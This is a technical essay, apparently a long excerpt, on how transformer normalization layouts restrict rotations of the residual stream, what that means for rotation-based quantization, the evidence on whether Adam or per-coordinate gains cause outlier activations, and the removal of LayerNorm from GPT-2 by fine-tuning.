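In the formulas below, $G\,n(\cdot)$ denotes a normalization, where $n$ divides a vector by its norm and $G$ is the diagonal matrix of gains multiplied by $\sqrt d$.

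### Normalizing what a layer writes

OLMo 2 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, describe moving its normalization from the input of each layer to the output, mainly to make training more stable:

$$x \;\leftarrow\; x + G\,n\big(F(x)\big)$$

Here $F$ is the whole attention or MLP layer, including its writing matrix. Google's Gemma 3 normalizes both the input and the output:

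$$x \;\leftarrow\; x + G_{\text{out}}\,n\big(F(G_{\text{in}}\,n(x))\big)$$

Suppose we rotate the stream to $Qx$. The reading weights undo the rotation (in Gemma's case after absorbing $G_{\text{in}}$), the writing matrix produces $QF$, and division gives $Q\,n(F)$. The gains then act on this rotated vector, so the layer adds $GQ\,n(F)$ when it should add $QG\,n(F)$. Multiplying by $QGQ^\top$ instead of $G$ would fix this, but that matrix is dense for most rotations, and the gains can only form a diagonal one. In a pre-norm model, the next reading matrix can absorb the gains, but an output norm is followed by the residual addition, which has no weights to absorb them.

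The gains can't move backwards into the writing matrix either, because the division is in the way and doesn't commute with unequal stretching.

No other choice of weights works, because division puts the writing matrix's output on a sphere whatever the matrix is, and no gains can turn that sphere into the tilted ellipsoid that a general rotation requires. OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 therefore have a privileged basis in the architectural sense. The only changes of basis they still allow are reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs, unless two coordinates have equal gains in every output norm.

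OLMo 2 comes close to letting us rescale individual coordinates of the stream, a freedom that pre-norm models lack. Its layers read the stream without dividing by its norm, so we could double one coordinate by doubling its embedding entries and output gains, then halve the matching reading weights, and every layer would compute the same thing as before. Only the final normalization before the unembedding would give a different result.

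According to Walsh and colleagues, the first OLMo models applied LayerNorm without gains or biases to the input of each sublayer. Centering the weights that write to the residual stream is therefore enough to allow every rotation of the stream.

### Which models have output norms?

Papers name these layouts inconsistently. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes its layout as "post-norm and pre-norm with RMSNorm", but "post-norm" more often means the layout of the original 2017 transformer, which normalizes after the residual addition. Walsh and colleagues call OLMo 2's layout "reordered norm", while *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), which studies long-context training, calls it "post-sublayer-norm". *Peri-LN* (2025) uses the name in its title for normalization on both sides of a sublayer and treats OLMo 2 as a variant. *LayerRoPE* (2026) groups OLMo 2 with post-norm models but distinguishes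 the two formulas in a footnote. Checking whether the normalization comes before or after the residual addition is safer than relying on the name.

*Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) notes that Gemma 1 used only pre-norm, while Gemma 2, 3 and 4 normalize both before and after each sublayer. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* also lists this arrangement among the parts that Gemma 4 keeps. *LayerRoPE* identifies GLM-4 9B as another model with norms on both sides. The model described in the *Olmo 3* (2025) report closely follows OLMo 2's architecture, and *ArchSpace* (2026), a system for recording architecture research, lists the reordered RMSNorm in its OLMo 3 configuration.

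Adding a norm on the reading side as well seems to matter little for training. *Peri-LN* compared the OLMo 2 layout with the two-sided layout and found similar loss and stability, with a slight advantage for the two-sided layout at 400 million and 1 billion parameters.

### What this means for rotation-based quantization

Recent quantization methods that rotate the stream, such as *ConQuR* (2026) and *PrismQuant* (2026), still begin by folding the gains into the weights that read from it. Neither method has a step to remove an output gain.

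*Astro* (2026), which avoids rotations, objects that fusing a rotation into RMSNorm turns a low-compute step with $d$ parameters into a dense layer with $d^2$. This is accurate for output norms but overstates the problem for pre-norm models, where folding the gains avoids the dense layer.

One workaround is to compute each output norm in the old coordinates and multiply the result by $Q$ before adding it to the stream. Raschka gives Gemma 4 31B's width as 5,376 and its depth as 60 layers. With two output norms per layer, a general rotation would add about 3.5 billion multiplications per token, equal to roughly 11% of the model's 30.7 billion parameters. A Hadamard rotation needs far less arithmetic, but it would still run 120 times per token. Engineers can also leave the stream unrotated and rotate only the copy that enters each quantized matrix, which works for any layout but also takes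 extra time.

A tool written to fold normalization gains into Llama's weights can corrupt Gemma in two ways. The first involves a layer name that the two models use differently. The documentation of Forgather, a project that reimplements Gemma 3, lists four normalization layers per block, including `post_attention_layernorm` and `pre_feedforward_layernorm`. In Llama's code, `post_attention_layernorm` is the MLP's input norm, so its gains can be folded into the MLP's reading weights. In Gemma it is attention's output norm, and folding its gains into those weights would corrupt the model. The second is that Gemma stores each gain minus 1. If the tool folds the input norms' gains and then resets the stored values to 1, as it would for Llama, the actual gains become 2.

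### The original post-norm layout

The 2017 transformer normalizes the sum of the stream and the layer's output. Leaving out the bias and mean subtraction,

$$x \;\leftarrow\; G\,n\big(x + F(x)\big)$$

Without gains, normalizing after the addition allows every rotation, because $n(Qx + QF) = Q\,n(x+F)$. Ashkboos and colleagues write their general algorithm with this layout, and their theorem about rotating the whole network also holds for it.

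Their method of folding gains doesn't work here. The next layer's reading weights can absorb $G$, but the skip connection also takes the output of the gains to the next addition, and that path has no matrix to absorb $G$. Suppose the gains are $(2,1)$ and the sum is $(3,4)$, so the stream becomes $(1.2,0.8)$. If the next layer writes $(0,1)$, the new sum is $(1.2,1.8)$. A model with the gains folded only into the reading weights would carry $(0.6,0.8)$ forward and get $(0.6,1.8)$. The two sums point in different directions, so the next division can't correct the error, because it only changes length.

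In a post-norm transformer, the ellipsoid argument applies to the residual stream itself, because each normalization puts the stream on an ellipsoid aligned with the axes. The coordinates can still be reordered without changing what the model computes. Sweeney proves that if a layer and its normalization both commute with a change of coordinates, so does the post-norm block built from them. Randomly reordering the coordinates of BERT-base, a post-norm model with LayerNorm, changed its outputs by at most 0.00002.

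Unequal gains also get in the way of folding LayerNorm's mean subtraction. Without gains or a bias, each LayerNorm's output has zero mean, so the skip connection carries nothing that the next LayerNorm would need to center. With unequal gains, the mean is generally nonzero and varies with the input. (Guo and colleagues listed BERT's LayerNorms as foldable. For exact folding, that conclusion needs the zero mean, which a trained BERT's gains would normally break.)

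### Gains that depend on the input

Diffusion transformers generate images by removing noise over many steps. Many use adaptive LayerNorm (AdaLN), which computes its gains and bias from information such as the current noise level. A layer then receives $G(c)\,n(x) + b(c)$, where $c$ is that information and $x$ is already centered. A reading matrix follows, but it is fixed while the gains change with $c$.

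To rotate the stream, we need a new reading matrix $W'$ and new gains $G'(c)$ that satisfy

$$W'\,G'(c)\,Q = W_{\text{in}}\,G(c) \quad\text{for every } c$$

If $W_{\text{in}}$ discards no directions, then $G(c)\,Q^\top G'(c)^{-1}$ must be the same matrix for every $c$. Its entries are $g_i(c)\,Q_{ji}/g'_j(c)$, so $Q$ can mix two old coordinates only if the ratio of their gains never changes. For example, $Q$ can mix two coordinates whose gains are $(2,1)$ at one noise level and $(4,2)$ at another, because the reading matrix can absorb the fixed part $(2,1)$ and the remaining factor is the same for both coordinates. If the gains were $(1,2)$ at the second noise level, the ratio would change from $2$ to $1/2$ and $Q$ could not mix them.

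In *KroQuant*, Bouquet, Khodamoradi and colleagues (2026) tested several normalization layers numerically. They rotated 32 random vectors of width 64, normalized them and rotated them back, then compared the results with normalizing the original vectors directly.

| Normalization | Largest deviation | What breaks the symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 0.0000017 | nothing (rounding error only) |
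| LayerNorm | 0.92 | mean subtraction |
| BatchNorm | 1.3 | separate statistics for each coordinate |
| GroupNorm | 2.1 | separate statistics for each group of coordinates |
| AdaLN | 4.2 | mean subtraction, gains and bias |
| AdaRMSNorm | 4.4 | gains and bias |

The entries of a normalized vector are typically around 1, so these errors are large. The RMSNorm result must be for division with equal gains, since unequal gains would have produced a visible error.

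The largest deviation among 2,048 entries overstates LayerNorm's typical error. For Gaussian vectors, removing the mean along the wrong direction changes a typical entry by about $\sqrt{2/d}$, which is 0.18 at width 64 and 0.02 at width 4,096. The error from unequal gains doesn't shrink with width. Sweeney's sign flips in GPT-2 showed that a trained model can still be sensitive to the mean.

BatchNorm and GroupNorm are rare in language models. BatchNorm normalizes each coordinate using its mean and spread over a batch of examples. These statistics are usually fixed after training, so the layer becomes a linear map plus a constant and can often be merged into an adjacent linear layer. GroupNorm splits the coordinates into groups and applies a separate LayerNorm to each. Even without gains, it allows no rotation that mixes coordinates from different groups, though it does allow swapping whole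 groups of equal size.

Bouquet and colleagues conclude that diffusion transformers have to transform their activations at run time. They say that language models can absorb such transforms through RMSNorm ahead of time, except with output norms. To limit the added run time, they transform blocks of 32 coordinates separately. Quantizing 4,096 tokens of width 4,096 on an AMD GPU took 22.6 microseconds without a transform, 23.9 with their block transform, and 68.0 with a full-width Hadamard rotation.

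Small blocks lose some of the benefit of rotation because they can spread a large value over only 32 coordinates. On the image model PixArt-Σ, fixed Hadamard blocks and rescaling each coordinate both scored 17.5 on a measure of image quality where lower is better. Learned blocks, which don't have to be rotations, scored 16.9, close to the original model's 16.6.

### Normalizing queries and keys

Many recent models, including Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3, normalize the queries and keys inside attention, usually for training stability. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a survey of 40 technical reports on open models, finds that this normalization is what distinguishes Qwen3's code from Llama's.

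Normalizing the queries and keys doesn't restrict rotations of the residual stream, because the queries and keys stay the same when the stream and the weights that read from it rotate together. Qwen3 uses this normalization, so its residual stream can be rotated in all the same ways as an ordinary pre-norm model's.

The coordinates inside a head do lose freedom. In the usual form, which *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) writes out, each head divides its query and key by their own root mean squares and multiplies them by gains. Ignoring position encoding, the attention score is proportional to

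$$\sum_j g^q_j\, g^k_j\; n(q)_j\, n(k)_j$$

Without normalization of the queries and keys, we could multiply the queries by any invertible matrix and compensate in the keys. Dividing by the norm leaves only rotations, and if the products of the gains $g^q_j g^k_j$ are unequal, only reorderings and sign flips remain. Rotary position embeddings restrict the options further. OLMo 2 and 3 use one divisor for all heads, according to *Cracks in the Foundation*, but this still doesn't restrict rotations of the residual stream. These designs don't normalize the values, so methods such as *PrismQuant* can still rotate them within each head.

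### The symmetry group of each layout

The table assumes RMSNorm, a final normalization before the unembedding, and gains that distinguish every pair of coordinates. The adaptive row also assumes that the gains vary independently with the input. "After folding" means the weights have absorbed every gain they can. If a LayerNorm's mean subtraction can't be folded into the weights, the sign flips must apply to all coordinates or none.

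| Layout | Update | Symmetry without gains | Symmetry with gains, after folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm (Llama, Qwen3) | $x + F(N(x))$ | all rotations | all rotations |
| Output norm (OLMo 2, Olmo 3) | $x + N(F(x))$ | all rotations | reorderings and sign flips |
| Input and output norms (Gemma 2, 3 and 4) | $x + N(F(N(x)))$ | all rotations | reorderings and sign flips |
| Original post-norm (2017 transformer, BERT) | $N(x + F(x))$ | all rotations | reorderings and sign flips |
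| Adaptive pre-norm (diffusion transformers) | $x + F(N_c(x))$ | all rotations | reorderings and sign flips |
| Query-key norm added to any layout | inside $F$ | no change | no change |

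## Do normalization layers cause the outlier coordinates seen in trained models?

The researcher Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. Most pre-norm transformers allow any rotation of the residual stream, and this symmetry gives no reason for particular coordinates to stand out after training. A feature stored along a random direction puts about $1/\sqrt d$ of its length on each coordinate, which is less than 3% at width 1,280. Elhage and colleagues argued in 2023 that something in the model or its training must break the symmetry.

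Experiments that vary both the learned gains and the optimizer suggest that either the gains or Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, can align outliers with the coordinate axes. The gains act on each coordinate separately, and Adam's updates also depend on the choice of axes. Outlier coordinates also appear in models without per-coordinate gains.

### The kurtosis test

To detect a privileged basis without choosing a threshold for "large", Elhage and colleagues treat the $d$ numbers in one token's vector as a statistical sample and compute its kurtosis:

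$$\text{kurtosis}(x) = \frac{\frac1d\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^4}{\Big(\frac1d\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2\Big)^2}$$

The fourth power in kurtosis gives extreme entries a lot of weight. A large Gaussian sample has a kurtosis of about 3. If 1,279 entries are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and the last entry is 20, the kurtosis is about 74. If only one entry is nonzero, the kurtosis is close to the number of entries, $d$.

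A random basis gives 3 because of how random directions look in coordinates. The standard way to pick one is to draw $d$ independent Gaussian numbers and rescale the resulting vector to length 1. This works because a Gaussian cloud with the same spread in every direction looks the same after any rotation. A feature that points in a random direction therefore contributes Gaussian-looking numbers to the coordinates. The stream is a sum of such features, and a sum of independent Gaussians is also Gaussian. (At width 1,280, the exact average kurtosis is 2.995.)

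The kurtosis test detects alignment with the axes, not large activations as such, because even an enormous feature along a random direction gives a kurtosis of about 3. Elhage and colleagues confirmed this on their own model, whose activations had a kurtosis far above 3 before a fixed random rotation and almost exactly 3 after it.

A kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that the basis is unprivileged. The kurtosis would also be 3 if each coordinate represented its own feature and the features' values followed a Gaussian distribution. Elhage and colleagues think this is unlikely because they expect many features to be sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, which produces heavy tails. The test also can't detect whether the architecture privileges a basis. In OLMo 2, the gains on the output norms do this regardless of the activations' kurtosis.

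### What the 2023 experiments ruled out

Elhage and colleagues ran 131,072 tokens through a 200-million-parameter model and counted the coordinates whose absolute value ever exceeded 6. A typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280, and the number grew with depth. These outliers were frequent enough to experiment on, although Dettmers had suggested that they appear only inconsistently in models this small.

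They tested LayerNorm first, by training the model described earlier, which has a single gain and no mean subtraction. It predicted text as well as the original, and its activations were "if anything, even more heavy-tailed". So outliers require neither mean subtraction nor per-coordinate gains. Per-coordinate gains could still contribute, because another cause could produce outliers by itself and hide the effect of removing the gains.

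The next possible cause was limited numerical precision. Rotating the trained model's weights had already shown that its forward pass didn't rely on particular coordinates, but rounding could still have affected training. The researchers therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations inserted wherever a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation for every read and write.

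| Model | Kurtosis in the stream | Kurtosis at the MLP's input, after the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| No rotation | far above 3 | far above 3 |
| Shared rotation | almost exactly 3 | about as high as without rotation |
| Independent rotations | almost exactly 3 | slightly raised, mostly in early layers |

All the models reached the same loss, apart from noise.

In the shared-rotation model, the outliers appeared in the coordinates that the weight matrices use, not in those of the stream. With a single-gain norm, the algebra guarantees this result, because the shared-rotation model is the original model written in other coordinates. Every gradient with respect to the weights is the same, so only rounding can make the two training runs differ. The result is therefore strong evidence against rounding errors in the stream as the cause of the outliers, but it can't distinguish between the other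 possible causes.

In the model with independent rotations, each layer's weights have their own axes, and the heavy tails nearly vanish. A single layer seems to produce only a slight preference for its axes, which adds up to large outliers when all layers share the same axes. The loss is unchanged, so a transformer doesn't need its layers to share axes to work well.

Elhage and colleagues concluded that Adam was the most likely cause, since it was the strongest remaining operation they knew of that depends on the axes. They reached this conclusion by elimination, called it provisional, and allowed that an unidentified mechanism could be responsible.

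### Why Adam depends on the axes

Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the weights. If we rotate the coordinates, the gradient rotates with them, and so does the step. Adding momentum, which averages the gradient over recent steps, doesn't change this. (Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, computes the gradient on a random batch of examples, which doesn't change it either.)

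Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, $m_i$ for its gradient and $v_i$ for the square of its gradient, and changes the weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The division happens separately for each weight. On the first step, after Adam's standard correction for starting the averages at zero, $m_i$ is the gradient and $\sqrt{v_i}$ is its absolute value. Every weight with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by almost the same distance.

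Take a gradient of $(3,4)$ and the rotation that sends it to $(5,0)$. The table leaves out the learning rate and the minus sign.

| Optimizer | Step | Step, then rotated | Step from the rotated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (3, 4) | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |
| Adam, first step | (1, 1) | (1.4, −0.2) | (1, 0) |

Gradient descent makes the same change to a model in the original and rotated coordinate systems, but Adam doesn't. Two copies of a model that start as rotations of each other can therefore compute different functions after many steps of training with Adam.

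This explains how Adam could favor the axes, but not why it would produce a few huge coordinates. Its first step makes the entries more equal. Later, the ratio $m_i/\sqrt{v_i}$ stays near 1 or $-1$ for a weight whose gradient keeps pointing the same way, and near 0 for a weight whose gradient is mostly noise. Consistent updates to one coordinate could therefore accumulate while noisier ones cancel out. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that the largest weights in their own models were in the rows and columns that act on outlier coordinates, so the optimizer must have given those weights unusually large updates. None of this predicts which coordinates will grow, or how far.

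### Adam against gradient descent

The most direct test is to train the same model with each optimizer. This is practical for a transformer with 12 million parameters trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories. The model's excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 throughout training with SGD and momentum. Adam reached the same loss in about a sixteenth of the steps, so few people would train a large language model with SGD.

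One model of this size can't settle the question, but Kaul and colleagues found the same contrast in a GPT-2-style model with 130 million parameters and a single gain in each normalization layer. For comparison, a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3.

| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (Adam without momentum) | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
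| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |

The SGD models trained for eight times as many steps as the others. With that extra training, models trained using SGD with momentum predicted text better than those trained using Adam, so poor training alone doesn't explain their low kurtosis.

Raising $\epsilon$ also moves Adam gradually towards gradient descent. When $\epsilon$ is much larger than $\sqrt{v_i}$, every weight moves by about $\eta m_i/\epsilon$, which is gradient descent with momentum. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, raised $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$. In a 7-billion-parameter pre-norm model, this kept the peak kurtosis below 10, versus over 600 in the standard run, but the model learned much more slowly. In a 125-million-parameter model, the same change only lowered kurtosis from 61.4 to 43.6. A smaller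 learning rate also reduced outliers, in some cases without slowing learning.

(Their kurtosis is a different measure. They first compute each coordinate's root mean square over many tokens, then take the ratio of moments across coordinates without subtracting a mean. The result is 1 if all coordinates are equally active and $d$ if a single one dominates, so their numbers can't be compared directly with the others here.)

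These comparisons are good evidence that the choice of optimizer matters. They are weaker evidence that Adam's dependence on the axes is the reason, because SGD also differs from Adam in step size and needs many more steps. They provide little evidence about normalization, since only the optimizer changes. A better test of the role of the axes would keep Adam's adaptive steps and change only the axes in which it computes them.

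### Giving Adam different axes

Kaul and colleagues built such an optimizer, OrthoAdam. It multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, keeps Adam's running averages in the rotated coordinates, computes the step there, and rotates it back. Each set of weights gets its own rotation. This resembles the independent-rotations experiment, except that the rotations are in the optimizer and the model is unchanged.

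They also varied the normalization, so their results separate the effects of the optimizer and the gains more clearly than any others so far. The table gives the kurtosis of six versions of the 130-million-parameter model.

| Normalization | Adam | OrthoAdam |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm, one gain per coordinate | 245 | 188 |
| RMSNorm, one gain per coordinate | 230 | 381 |
| RMSNorm, one gain for all coordinates | 140 | 3.0 |

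Replacing only Adam left heavy tails, and so did removing only the per-coordinate gains. Kurtosis fell to the Gaussian value only with both changes. All six models have perplexities between 26.5 and 26.8, so differences in quality can't explain the pattern.

Kaul and colleagues name adaptive optimizers as the primary cause of the outliers, but their table supports a weaker claim, that in this setup either Adam's axes or per-coordinate gains are enough to produce outliers without the other. I wouldn't read much into the rise from 230 to 381, since the table doesn't show how much the results vary between random seeds.

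All six models use a modified softmax in attention, which adds 1 to the denominator so that a head can attend to almost nothing. With the ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam and a single gain together gave a kurtosis of 323, most of which probably comes from the first token of each text. In a longer run with the ordinary softmax and a single gain, OrthoAdam lowered the kurtosis of the other tokens from 142 to 20, but the first token's only from 515 to 446. Adding the modified softmax lowered these to 7 and 10 respectively.

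The extreme values at the first token therefore seem to have a separate cause in attention. An attention head has to distribute its attention even when no token is useful to it, and it often puts that attention on the first token. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the open model gpt-oss, which gives each attention head a learned alternative to the first token, has no extreme values at particular tokens. But it still has coordinates that are unusually large at nearly every token, which are the outliers this section is about.

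He et al. tested other optimizers that work in rotated axes. One of them, SOAP, derives its axes from the gradients, updates those axes during training, and runs AdamW, the common variant of Adam, in them. In a 130-million-parameter model whose normalization had no gains, SOAP greatly reduced the outliers that AdamW produced.

They also got a low value in the 125-million-parameter model, which kept LayerNorm's gains. SOAP lowered their measure of kurtosis there from 61.4 to 5.1, while OrthoAdam barely helped Kaul and colleagues' LayerNorm model. The results may differ partly because the two groups define kurtosis differently, and perhaps also because SOAP adapts its axes to the gradients while OrthoAdam chooses them at random. Until someone runs both optimizers on the same model and measures the results the same way, it's hard to say how often per-coordinate gains are enough to produce outliers.

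### How could gains produce outliers?

In a pre-norm model, a gain multiplies only the copy of the stream that a layer reads, so it can enlarge a coordinate of the stream itself only through its effect on training. In BERT, which is post-norm, the gains act on the stream directly. Qiu and colleagues recount that researchers traced BERT's outliers mainly to LayerNorm's gains and biases.

The learned gains in pre-norm models shrink outliers. Qiu and colleagues examined a model with 24.6 billion parameters in which coordinate 304 was an outlier at every token. Most gains stayed close to 1, but the gain for coordinate 304 was well below 1 in every layer and fell as low as 0.004. Little of the outlier therefore reached the layers, though it had already increased the norm that divided the other coordinates.

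This suggests how gains could favor the axes. Suppose a large component in the stream helps control the norm but does harm if layers read it. If the component lies along a coordinate axis, lowering one gain suppresses it for every matrix that reads through that normalization layer, whereas each of those matrices would have to learn to ignore a component in any other direction. Per-coordinate gains would then make such a component easiest to suppress on the axes, even if the optimizer itself did not favor them. I infer this from the gains that Qiu and colleagues report. It fits the outliers that survived OrthoAdam, but no experiment described here tests it directly.

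Learned per-coordinate gains also give each coordinate its own effective learning rate, as the earlier one-neuron example showed, so even SGD depends somewhat on the choice of axes. The SGD runs by Kaul and colleagues used a single gain, so they don't test this effect. Training with SGD and per-coordinate gains at the same scale would show whether it is large enough to matter.

### Models trained with Muon

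Muon is a newer optimizer that replaces Adam for most weight matrices. It takes the momentum matrix $B$, writes it in terms of its singular values as $B = U\Sigma V^\top$, and uses approximately $UV^\top$ as the step. This keeps the matrix's singular directions but makes them all equally strong. If we rotate the stream, a reading matrix's momentum becomes $BQ^\top$, and

$$BQ^\top = U\Sigma\,(QV)^\top \quad\text{gives the step}\quad U(QV)^\top = (UV^\top)Q^\top$$

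Muon's step rotates with the stream. For a one-row matrix, Muon divides the momentum by its norm. The gradient $(3,4)$ gives the step $(0.6,0.8)$, and the rotated gradient $(5,0)$ gives $(1,0)$, which is the first step rotated the same way. RMSNorm's division treats a vector in the stream just as Muon treats this row, so the same proof applies.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, used Muon to train Llama-style models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Because Muon is slow on embeddings, they normally trained those with Adam. To compensate, they added a learned matrix after the embedding and another before the unembedding, so that the axes Adam works in no longer had to match those of the residual stream. The table gives excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian.

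| Optimizer for most matrices | Optimizer for embeddings | Gains | Extra embedding matrices | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | one per coordinate | no | 1,819 |
| Muon | Adam | one per coordinate | no | 1,575 |
| Muon | Muon | one per coordinate | no | 361 |
| Muon | Adam | one per coordinate | yes | 703 |
| Muon | Adam | one for all coordinates | no | 67 |
| Muon | Adam | one for all coordinates | yes | 0.04 |

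Switching most of the model from Adam to Muon hardly reduced the outliers. Replacing the per-coordinate gains with a single gain, while still using Muon, lowered kurtosis from 1,575 to 67. This is the best evidence that per-coordinate gains contribute to outliers in a model of more than a billion parameters. The remaining outliers disappeared once the extra matrices separated Adam's axes from those of the residual stream, so they seem to come from the embeddings.

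Park and colleagues highlight the comparison of 1,819 with 0.04, but those two models differ in three ways, so it doesn't measure the effect of Muon alone. The table also has no model trained with Adam and a single gain, which would show how much the gains matter under the usual optimizer. In Kaul and colleagues' smaller model, a single gain with Adam lowered kurtosis by only about 40%. In experiments by He and colleagues, the model whose normalization had no gains even had the highest kurtosis. So with Adam, removing the gains has had a modest and inconsistent effect.

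Park and colleagues also trained their full design on one trillion tokens, and no outliers emerged. With weights and activations stored in 4 bits, this model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. Training took about 2% longer. They used a single learned gain partly because, in early experiments with a fixed scale instead, one choice of scale slowed learning at first and another made training unstable later.

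Engineers now train some of the largest open models with Muon, including GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). Adam may still influence these models' axes, because AdamW usually trains the embeddings and all parameters that aren't matrices. In *Convergence of Practical Muon* (2026), for example, it trains the embeddings, the output matrix, the biases and the normalization parameters. The embeddings and gains are tied especially closely to the residual stream's coordinates, and in Park and colleagues' experiments they accounted for the difference between a kurtosis of 1,575 and one near zero.

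Comparisons made during fine-tuning are weaker evidence about where outliers come from, because the model already has whatever outliers it developed in pretraining, and we wouldn't expect a brief change of optimizer to remove them. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared models fine-tuned with Adam and with Muon on eight benchmarks. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four, slightly lower with Adam on two, and about equal on the other two.

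### Does the division itself contribute?

Dividing by the norm can't favor any axis, but it may still contribute to large activations that Adam or the gains then align with one. To test this, He and colleagues designed a transformer block without the usual normalization layers. They used Adam to train a 7-billion-parameter model built from these blocks. Its kurtosis stayed below 10, compared with over 600 for the pre-norm model, and the two models had matching loss. So Adam isn't enough to produce extreme outliers in every architecture.

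Besides removing normalization, the new block scales down what each layer adds to the residual stream, and normalizes queries and keys inside attention to keep training stable. Scaling down the layers' outputs also reduced outliers in an ordinary pre-norm model, so removing normalization can't account for the whole reduction.

They also derived an identity that helps explain how architecture and optimizer could interact. Take $n$ token vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from one layer, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1, and let $K$ be their version of kurtosis. Then

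$$n^2 d\,K \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j}\Big(\sum_{a} x_{a,i}\,x_{a,j}\Big)^2 \;=\; \sum_{a,b}\,(x_a^\top x_b)^2$$

where $i$ and $j$ run over coordinates, and $a$ and $b$ over tokens. The right side is larger when different tokens have similar vectors. With 128 tokens of equal length and a width of 1,280, $K$ can be at most 10 if the vectors are all perpendicular, but it can reach 1,280 if they are identical.

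Rotating the stream doesn't change the right side, because it contains only inner products. A rotation only changes how the total is divided between the two terms on the left. If all the tokens share the same vector, $K$ is 1,280 when that vector lies along an axis, but only about 3 when it points in a random direction. Similar token vectors therefore make large outliers possible, but something that depends on the axes has to produce them.

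The measurements fit this account. In a pre-norm model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer with the worst outliers reached a kurtosis above 1,000. That layer also had the most similar token vectors, and their average correlation peaked above 0.8 at around the same point in training. Bobby He and colleagues found that the link between similarity and outliers depends on whether the optimizer scales each weight's update separately. They attribute extreme outliers to an interaction between pre-norm layers and optimizers that do this, even when the normalization has no gains.

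Qiu and colleagues also reduced outliers without replacing Adam. They added a small learned gate after each normalization layer, which can rescale the output directly. In a 2-billion-parameter model, the largest activation fell from about 2,800 to 430, and the loss improved slightly. They argue that models develop outliers because a large entry increases the norm's denominator, which scales down the other entries, and that the gate provides another way to do this.

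*S2D* (2026), a paper on making models easier to quantize, takes the opposite view and calls outlier magnitudes "preventable artifacts" of AdamW. It cites the rotation experiments as confirmation that outliers aren't functionally necessary. I think this goes too far, because those experiments show only that a model can do without large values on particular coordinates. A large component spread evenly over 1,280 coordinates would pass the kurtosis test but add as much to the norm as it would on a single coordinate. So the component's size could be useful to the model even if its alignment with an axis is a side effect of training.

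## Can normalization be removed from a trained model?

Researchers have removed every LayerNorm from GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They briefly fine-tuned each model while replacing the divisor in each LayerNorm with a constant, and the resulting models predict text almost as well as the originals. Without division by the norm, any invertible linear change of coordinates can be applied to the residual stream and absorbed into the weights without changing the model's output, so even lengths and angles no longer have a fixed meaning.

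### Why remove it?

Folding absorbs mean subtraction, gains and bias into the adjacent weights, but it can't absorb the divisor, which depends on the whole residual stream. A component can therefore change a later neuron's value without writing along the direction that the neuron reads.

Suppose the stream is $(3,0)$, the normalization only divides by the norm, and a neuron has input weights $(5,0)$. Division gives $(1,0)$, so the neuron's value is 5. If another component adds $(0,4)$, the stream becomes $(3,4)$, division gives $(0.6,0.8)$, and the neuron's value drops to 3. The neuron gives the second coordinate no weight, but a change in that coordinate still affects the neuron by changing the norm. Almost every component influences almost every later one in this way, which makes it hard to isolate the few connections behind a particular behavior. If the divisor were always 5, the neuron's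 value would be 3 whether or not the other component added $(0,4)$.

Analysts usually freeze the scale, treating the divisor as a constant taken from one forward pass. This is only an approximation once they change the residual stream, but it is exact in a model without normalization. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, adds that nobody knew whether the division itself served an important function, which removing it would help to test.

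### Replacing the divisor with an average

Heimersheim developed the method on GPT-2 Small, and Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended it to all four GPT-2 sizes. Both replace LayerNorm with

$$\text{FakeLN}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\bar\sigma} + b_i$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the average standard deviation over many tokens. It is the same for every input, so the whole layer is linear apart from a constant, and the next reading matrix can absorb it.

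Freezing every LayerNorm at once breaks the model. In Heimersheim's attempts, the loss either overflowed or stayed far above 20, whereas guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 10.8. One problem is that no single constant suits every token. Most tokens have similar standard deviations, but the first token's vector can be nearly ten times longer than the rest, so dividing by the average leaves it nearly ten times too long. A real LayerNorm would correct the length at the next layer's input, but with constants everywhere the error remains and later layers can add to it.

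Baroni and colleagues therefore freeze one normalization at a time and let the model adapt for a few training steps before the next. They treat the normalization before attention as two separate copies, one for the queries and keys and one for the values, because Heimersheim had found the values more sensitive. The order is:

1. the normalizations before the MLPs, from the first layer to the last
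2. the copies that feed the queries and keys
3. the copies that feed the values
4. the final normalization before the unembedding

In GPT-2 Small, the removals run from step 20 to step 104, mostly two or three steps apart, and training continues to step 300. In GPT-2 XL, they run from step 50 to step 722 out of 800.

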